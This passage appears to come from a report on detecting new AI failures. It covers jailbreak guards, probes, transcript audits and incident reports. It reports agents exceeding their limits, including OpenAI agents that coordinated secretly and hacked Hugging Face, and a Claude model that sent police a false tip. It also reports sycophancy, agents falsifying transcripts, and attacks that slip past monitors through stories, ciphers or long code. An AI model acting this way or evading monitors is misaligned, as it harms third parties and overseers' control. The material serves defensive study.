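| Label as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | 22% |
| Label as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | 51% |

Measured by AUROC, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. If the probe had improved because the model was told to look for malice, the labels "A or B" should have helped much less. The gain in ranking is therefore not evidence that the probe detects harmfulness, and David and Fomin don't claim that it is. They attribute the gain to the act of classifying.

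The result also doesn't show that the probe reads something else, because a model with extensive safety training may sort a message by danger even when asked only to put it in one of two unnamed groups. David and Fomin suggest trying the same reminder with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If that probe also improved, the reminder would probably be making many properties of the input easier to read.

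The last column shows recall at a threshold strict enough for practical use. The real labels raised the Llama probe's recall by 20 points, while the meaningless ones lowered it by eight. Gemma's recall rose by 24 points with the real labels and 18 with the meaningless ones, and Qwen's rose by about four with either. Recall at such a low false-alarm rate varies a lot from test to test, but on Llama and Gemma the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets. Naming the failure seems to help separate the clearest attacks from ordinary messages, even though it hardly affects the overall ranking.

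David and Fomin used all but one of the attack datasets to find the direction in Gemma's activations that separates attacks from harmless prompts, then tested it on the dataset left out. It scored 0.74 without a reminder and about 0.93 with one. Any added text had this effect, including an irrelevant fact about the ocean, so some of the reminder's benefit on Gemma may come from reading the activations at a more consistent place. Llama and Qwen already scored at least 0.93 without a reminder.

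Like Fomin's main tests, these used new datasets but no new kinds of attack. The reminder helps a probe work on new datasets and adds almost no overhead, but nobody has shown that it helps with a kind of failure entirely missing from training.

### Updating after the first failure

Some researchers accept that a detector will miss the first cases of a new attack and try to make it catch later ones sooner. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this approach. After observing a successful jailbreak, its system uses a language model to summarise the trick and write about 1,000 variations on it, each aimed at a different harmful request. It then trains a guard on these variations and on harmless prompts.

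The test used six jailbreak strategies, and the guard started with a single example of each. After the update, attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and new variants of those strategies succeeded 93.6% less often. In one case, the guard had trained on requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher or as numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Across both kinds of attack, about 1.3% succeeded when the guard trained on the generated examples, compared with about 12% without them. Filters based on text patterns learned nearly as fast but did less well on the variants.

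The updated guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This may be partly because Peng and colleagues drew the harmless training and test prompts from the same collection. They also didn't test a seventh strategy that was new to the guard, so the results apply to variants of an attack that someone has already found.

#### Updating from one prompt at a time

AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues proposed after seeing Llama Guard miss disguised prompts, is designed to detect new attacks by itself. It is a small guard built on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. If a prompt is unusually far from both, the guard trains on it immediately, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

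Yang and colleagues tested this with ten types of jailbreak. The distance measure picked out about 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. The guard then needed a median of two updates, each taking 0.6 seconds, to reach its best score on a type, though the slowest type took 38 updates. Zulu prompts and encoded prompts were among the hardest to learn.

The guard seemed to forget little during the updates. Its F1 on 954 ordinary prompts stayed near 85%, moving by no more than 0.4 points. However, 640 of those prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 80%. When Yang and colleagues updated all the guard's weights instead of a few, it caught every new attack and its F1 was 80%, so it may have been flagging almost everything.

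A larger problem is that every prompt used for updating was an attack. In real use, a harmless message in Zulu would also look unfamiliar and could trigger an update that teaches the guard to block other harmless messages in Zulu. The test couldn't show whether this happens because its ordinary prompts were short and in plain English. Like other novelty detectors, the method also doesn't help with new kinds of harm in familiar language.

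#### Keeping a library of past attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. Its system keeps one library of known jailbreaks, a second of attack strategies summarized from research papers, and a third of answers that successful jailbreaks produced. One AI agent compares each incoming prompt with the first two libraries, and another compares the model's answer with the third. When the second agent catches a jailbreak that the first missed, the system adds the prompt to the first library.

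Starting with no outside material, the prompt check went from catching 3% of attacks to catching 80% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. It learned to catch attacks built from a fixed template after only a few examples. It did much worse on two methods in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, because the resulting prompts vary too much for comparison with past cases to help.

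Adding an entry to a library can't erase the entries for older attacks, but each new entry may also resemble some harmless prompts. With full libraries, the system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, and caught 94% of attacks on one model, compared with Llama Guard 4's 72%. It is also slow, taking 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check the answer. The two checks together cost about $0.009.

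#### Who notices the first failure

None of these systems can update until something recognises a failure. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review will find successful jailbreaks, and used a language model as the reviewer. AdaptiveGuard relies on the prompt looking unusual. GuardrailAgent relies on its answer check, which is the weakest part of the system. On jailbreaks that had definitely produced harmful answers, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses. If each miss had the same independent chance of being caught, about five attacks would succeed before one was caught and added to the library. A new style of attack that the answer check always missed would never be added.

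Peng and colleagues point out that fast updating suits failures that do limited damage each time. It is a poor defence where a single answer could cause a disaster.

### What someone has to know in advance

Suppose a company's model starts leaving bad news out of its summaries of financial reports, and nobody there has thought of this as a failure. Broader training would help only if someone had already listed misleading omissions as something to detect. The company could then generate thousands of examples in many styles and train a fast, cheap classifier. Otherwise, it would only generate more examples of other failures.

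Writing a rule takes less foresight. The rule "A summary must not leave the reader with a false impression" covers the missing bad news even if whoever wrote it was thinking only of wrong figures. A judge would need the original report as well as the summary, much as Anthropic's classifier needed the prompt to decode the answer. The judge would also have to apply a vague rule consistently, which is difficult for current models. Still, of the three remedies, only this one could catch the first case of a new kind of failure before anyone has named that kind.

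Fast updating doesn't require predicting new failures, but someone must first recognise a real case. That is harder here than with a jailbreak, because every sentence in the summary may be true. The company could run a slow judge with a broad rule over stored summaries each night, have a person check what it flags, and use each confirmed case to generate training examples for a faster detector. The faster detector could then learn only from cases the judge had caught.

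## Reports from deployed systems

Companies' accounts of real incidents sometimes show who noticed a failure that nobody was testing for, which benchmarks can't do. Detection can fail because nobody built a check for the failure, a check missed it, or nobody acted on a check's alarm. Training a detector on more varied failures would help mainly when a check missed the failure. Two of the cases below happened in companies' internal tests, but the models reached real systems outside.

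### A known failure with no test

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it much too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

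Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly concerned with malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. None of these measured sycophancy. The results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some staff who tried it by hand thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong.

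The rollout began on a Thursday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday, about three days after release, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Sycophancy was a known kind of failure. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but the company had not yet built its research on related problems into its launch tests. The user trial was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings as a training signal. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, whether or not its answers have improved.

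### Alarms that didn't stop an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products to measure everything the models could do. Its ordinary network security monitoring was still running and raised several alarms. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

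| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal server, which they took offline |
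| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident and told the company |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the attack and replaced some of the stolen credentials.

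The June alert shows that a detector built for one purpose can catch a new kind of failure. The tool looked for signs of network intrusion, and scanning is a familiar sign even when the intruder is a group of AI agents. But agents in a hacking test are also expected to scan, so the responders had a harmless explanation for the alert, an example of the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

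In June, the responders also discovered that agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or what it meant. A more sensitive detector might not have helped, because people had already found the board and didn't act on it.

One remedy is to have the detector stop the activity automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the decision that went wrong in June, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Hugging Face, whose break-in started on a Saturday, worked on responding faster instead. It says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal now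 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Searching old transcripts and replaying incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards against hacking that ship with Anthropic's products were off. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its other pre-release tests.

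Anthropic found the three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

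Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught 80% of such incidents would find all four 41% of the time, if its chances of catching each were independent. Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. And because the first pass looked for internet access, the search provides little evidence about failures that don't involve it.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. The new blocking monitors caught them reliably. The classifiers attached to one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.

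A newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the most serious incident. They were built to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, and the incident involved recklessness, so they missed the kind of failure they were designed to catch. The model's reasoning had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Cooney and colleagues' judge also relied on written reasoning and could be misled in the same way.

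Anthropic classifies the behaviour as a severe form of problems it had already seen, namely recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. But its tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests now include one.

### Probes for Gemini's traffic

Detectors can also miss a familiar attack because real traffic looks different from their training data. Kramár and colleagues measured this for the probes meant to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new kinds of input. Some test prompts contained a harmful request hidden in a large amount of code. Others used known jailbreaks, or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

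The table compares a plain linear probe, an attention probe (which learns to weight some tokens more than others), the design the team chose for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

| Test material | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
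| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. If a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,950 tokens in the prompt each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result, which is 10 in this example.

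Using the highest score risks false alarms, since a long harmless prompt offers hundreds of thousands of chances for one. Two related designs that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes it harder for one odd token to set off the alarm. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

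Better probe designs almost solved the problem of long inputs but hardly helped with attacks rewritten as stories. Adding harmless code around an attack leaves it mostly unchanged, so a probe can find it by focusing on the right part of the input, whereas rewriting it as a story changes the text the probe has to recognise. The selected probe also missed about a quarter of the test conversations that gradually turned malicious, even though its training data included similar ones.

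Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with the judge. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the differences were within wide margins of error, and it cost around a fiftieth as much as using the judge on every prompt. The combination doesn't help when the probe confidently classifies an attack as harmless, because the probe doesn't pass it to the judge, and this could easily happen with a new kind of attack.

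Google's deployed probes draw on these findings, but the miss rates in the table come from attacks that the team had collected or generated. To estimate how many real attacks the detector misses, an operator has to examine traffic that it didn't flag.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

The simplest way to estimate how many failures a detector misses is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose reviewers read n of these transcripts and find no failures. If a share p of all unflagged transcripts contained a failure, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the share, about 3/n. For 3,000 transcripts the bound is about 0.1%, so a million unflagged transcripts could still contain about 1,000 failures.

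In the earlier example, a company's detector caught 125 of 200 failures in a million transcripts. The other 75 are among the 989,877 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 3,000 of these has only about a 20% chance of including one. If the sample contains no failures, the company can conclude only that the detector missed no more than about 990. The detector's recall could then be anything from 11% to 100%, when the true figure is 62.5%. The company would have to read about 39,500 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure.

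Many failures that worry developers are so rare that checking for them takes a very large sample. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. An audit would need 30,000 clean outputs to support the first figure and 1.5 million to support the second. Both figures come from Anthropic's monitoring, so they don't include anything it missed.

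Audits work much better for common failures that nobody has thought to test for. If one in 20 of the updated GPT-4o's conversations had been noticeably sycophantic, a random sample of 59 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, though someone would still have had to recognise the sycophancy as a problem.

The bound holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the true bound is twice as high, and they may recognise far fewer than half of the failures of an unfamiliar kind. A language model can read many more transcripts than people can, but the resulting bound covers only failures the model can detect. Audits also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

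Reviewers can find more missed failures of known kinds if the operator samples more heavily from transcripts that scored just below the detector's threshold. Unseen kinds may score as low as harmless traffic, so part of the sample should still come at random from all unflagged transcripts.

### Looking for unexpected groups of behaviour

Someone reading transcripts one at a time can miss a pattern that would be obvious across a hundred similar ones. Some tools therefore group traffic without using failure labels. One is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use Claude. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a language model names each group. Analysts can then look through the names and sizes of the groups instead of the conversations.

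An operator could look for new failures by comparing the groups of conversations before and after an update. If "assistant encourages user to stop taking medication" grew from 60 conversations to 1,000 in samples of 300,000, an analyst would probably investigate even if nobody had listed this as a failure. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another in less than a week, and this kind of comparison might have shown that as a new and rapidly growing activity.

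The descriptions limit what such a tool can find. If the model describes only the topic of each conversation, sycophantic answers about cooking, business and health will end up in different groups and may not stand out in any of them. The operator has to ask for a description of how the assistant behaved, which means guessing where failures might appear. A failure that happens only once won't form a group.

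Groups also change for harmless reasons, such as exams or a holiday. If an operator tracks 1,000 groups and each has a 1% chance of a noticeable random change at each check, about ten will show one each time. An analyst then has to decide which changes matter, as with any detector that looks for the unusual. But the analyst gets a described pattern with many examples, which is easier to judge than the single strange transcript flagged by a novelty score.

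### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't provide a detection rate because they cover only failures that somebody found, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Published accounts may also leave the cause of a delay unclear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking actions they shouldn't have on real websites. On 18 July, one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. The tip was marked as spam, and police learned its source only when Anthropic told them in October.

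Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites TechCrunch's report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms in general, so they failed to cover the tip. The press coverage leaves out which monitors were running in July and what led Anthropic to the tip, so the delay could mean either that no detector covered this behavior or that one failed to catch it. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its report when it tested them, but those were known failures, and the test doesn't show how the tools would handle a new unexpected action.

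Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a security test in May, and that Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it knows of no important removals beyond those it marked. METR's remit didn't include OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the source for the dates of the alerts and the decisions that followed.

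METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. This would make published accounts more reliable and easier to compare, but investigators would still start from incidents that someone had already noticed.
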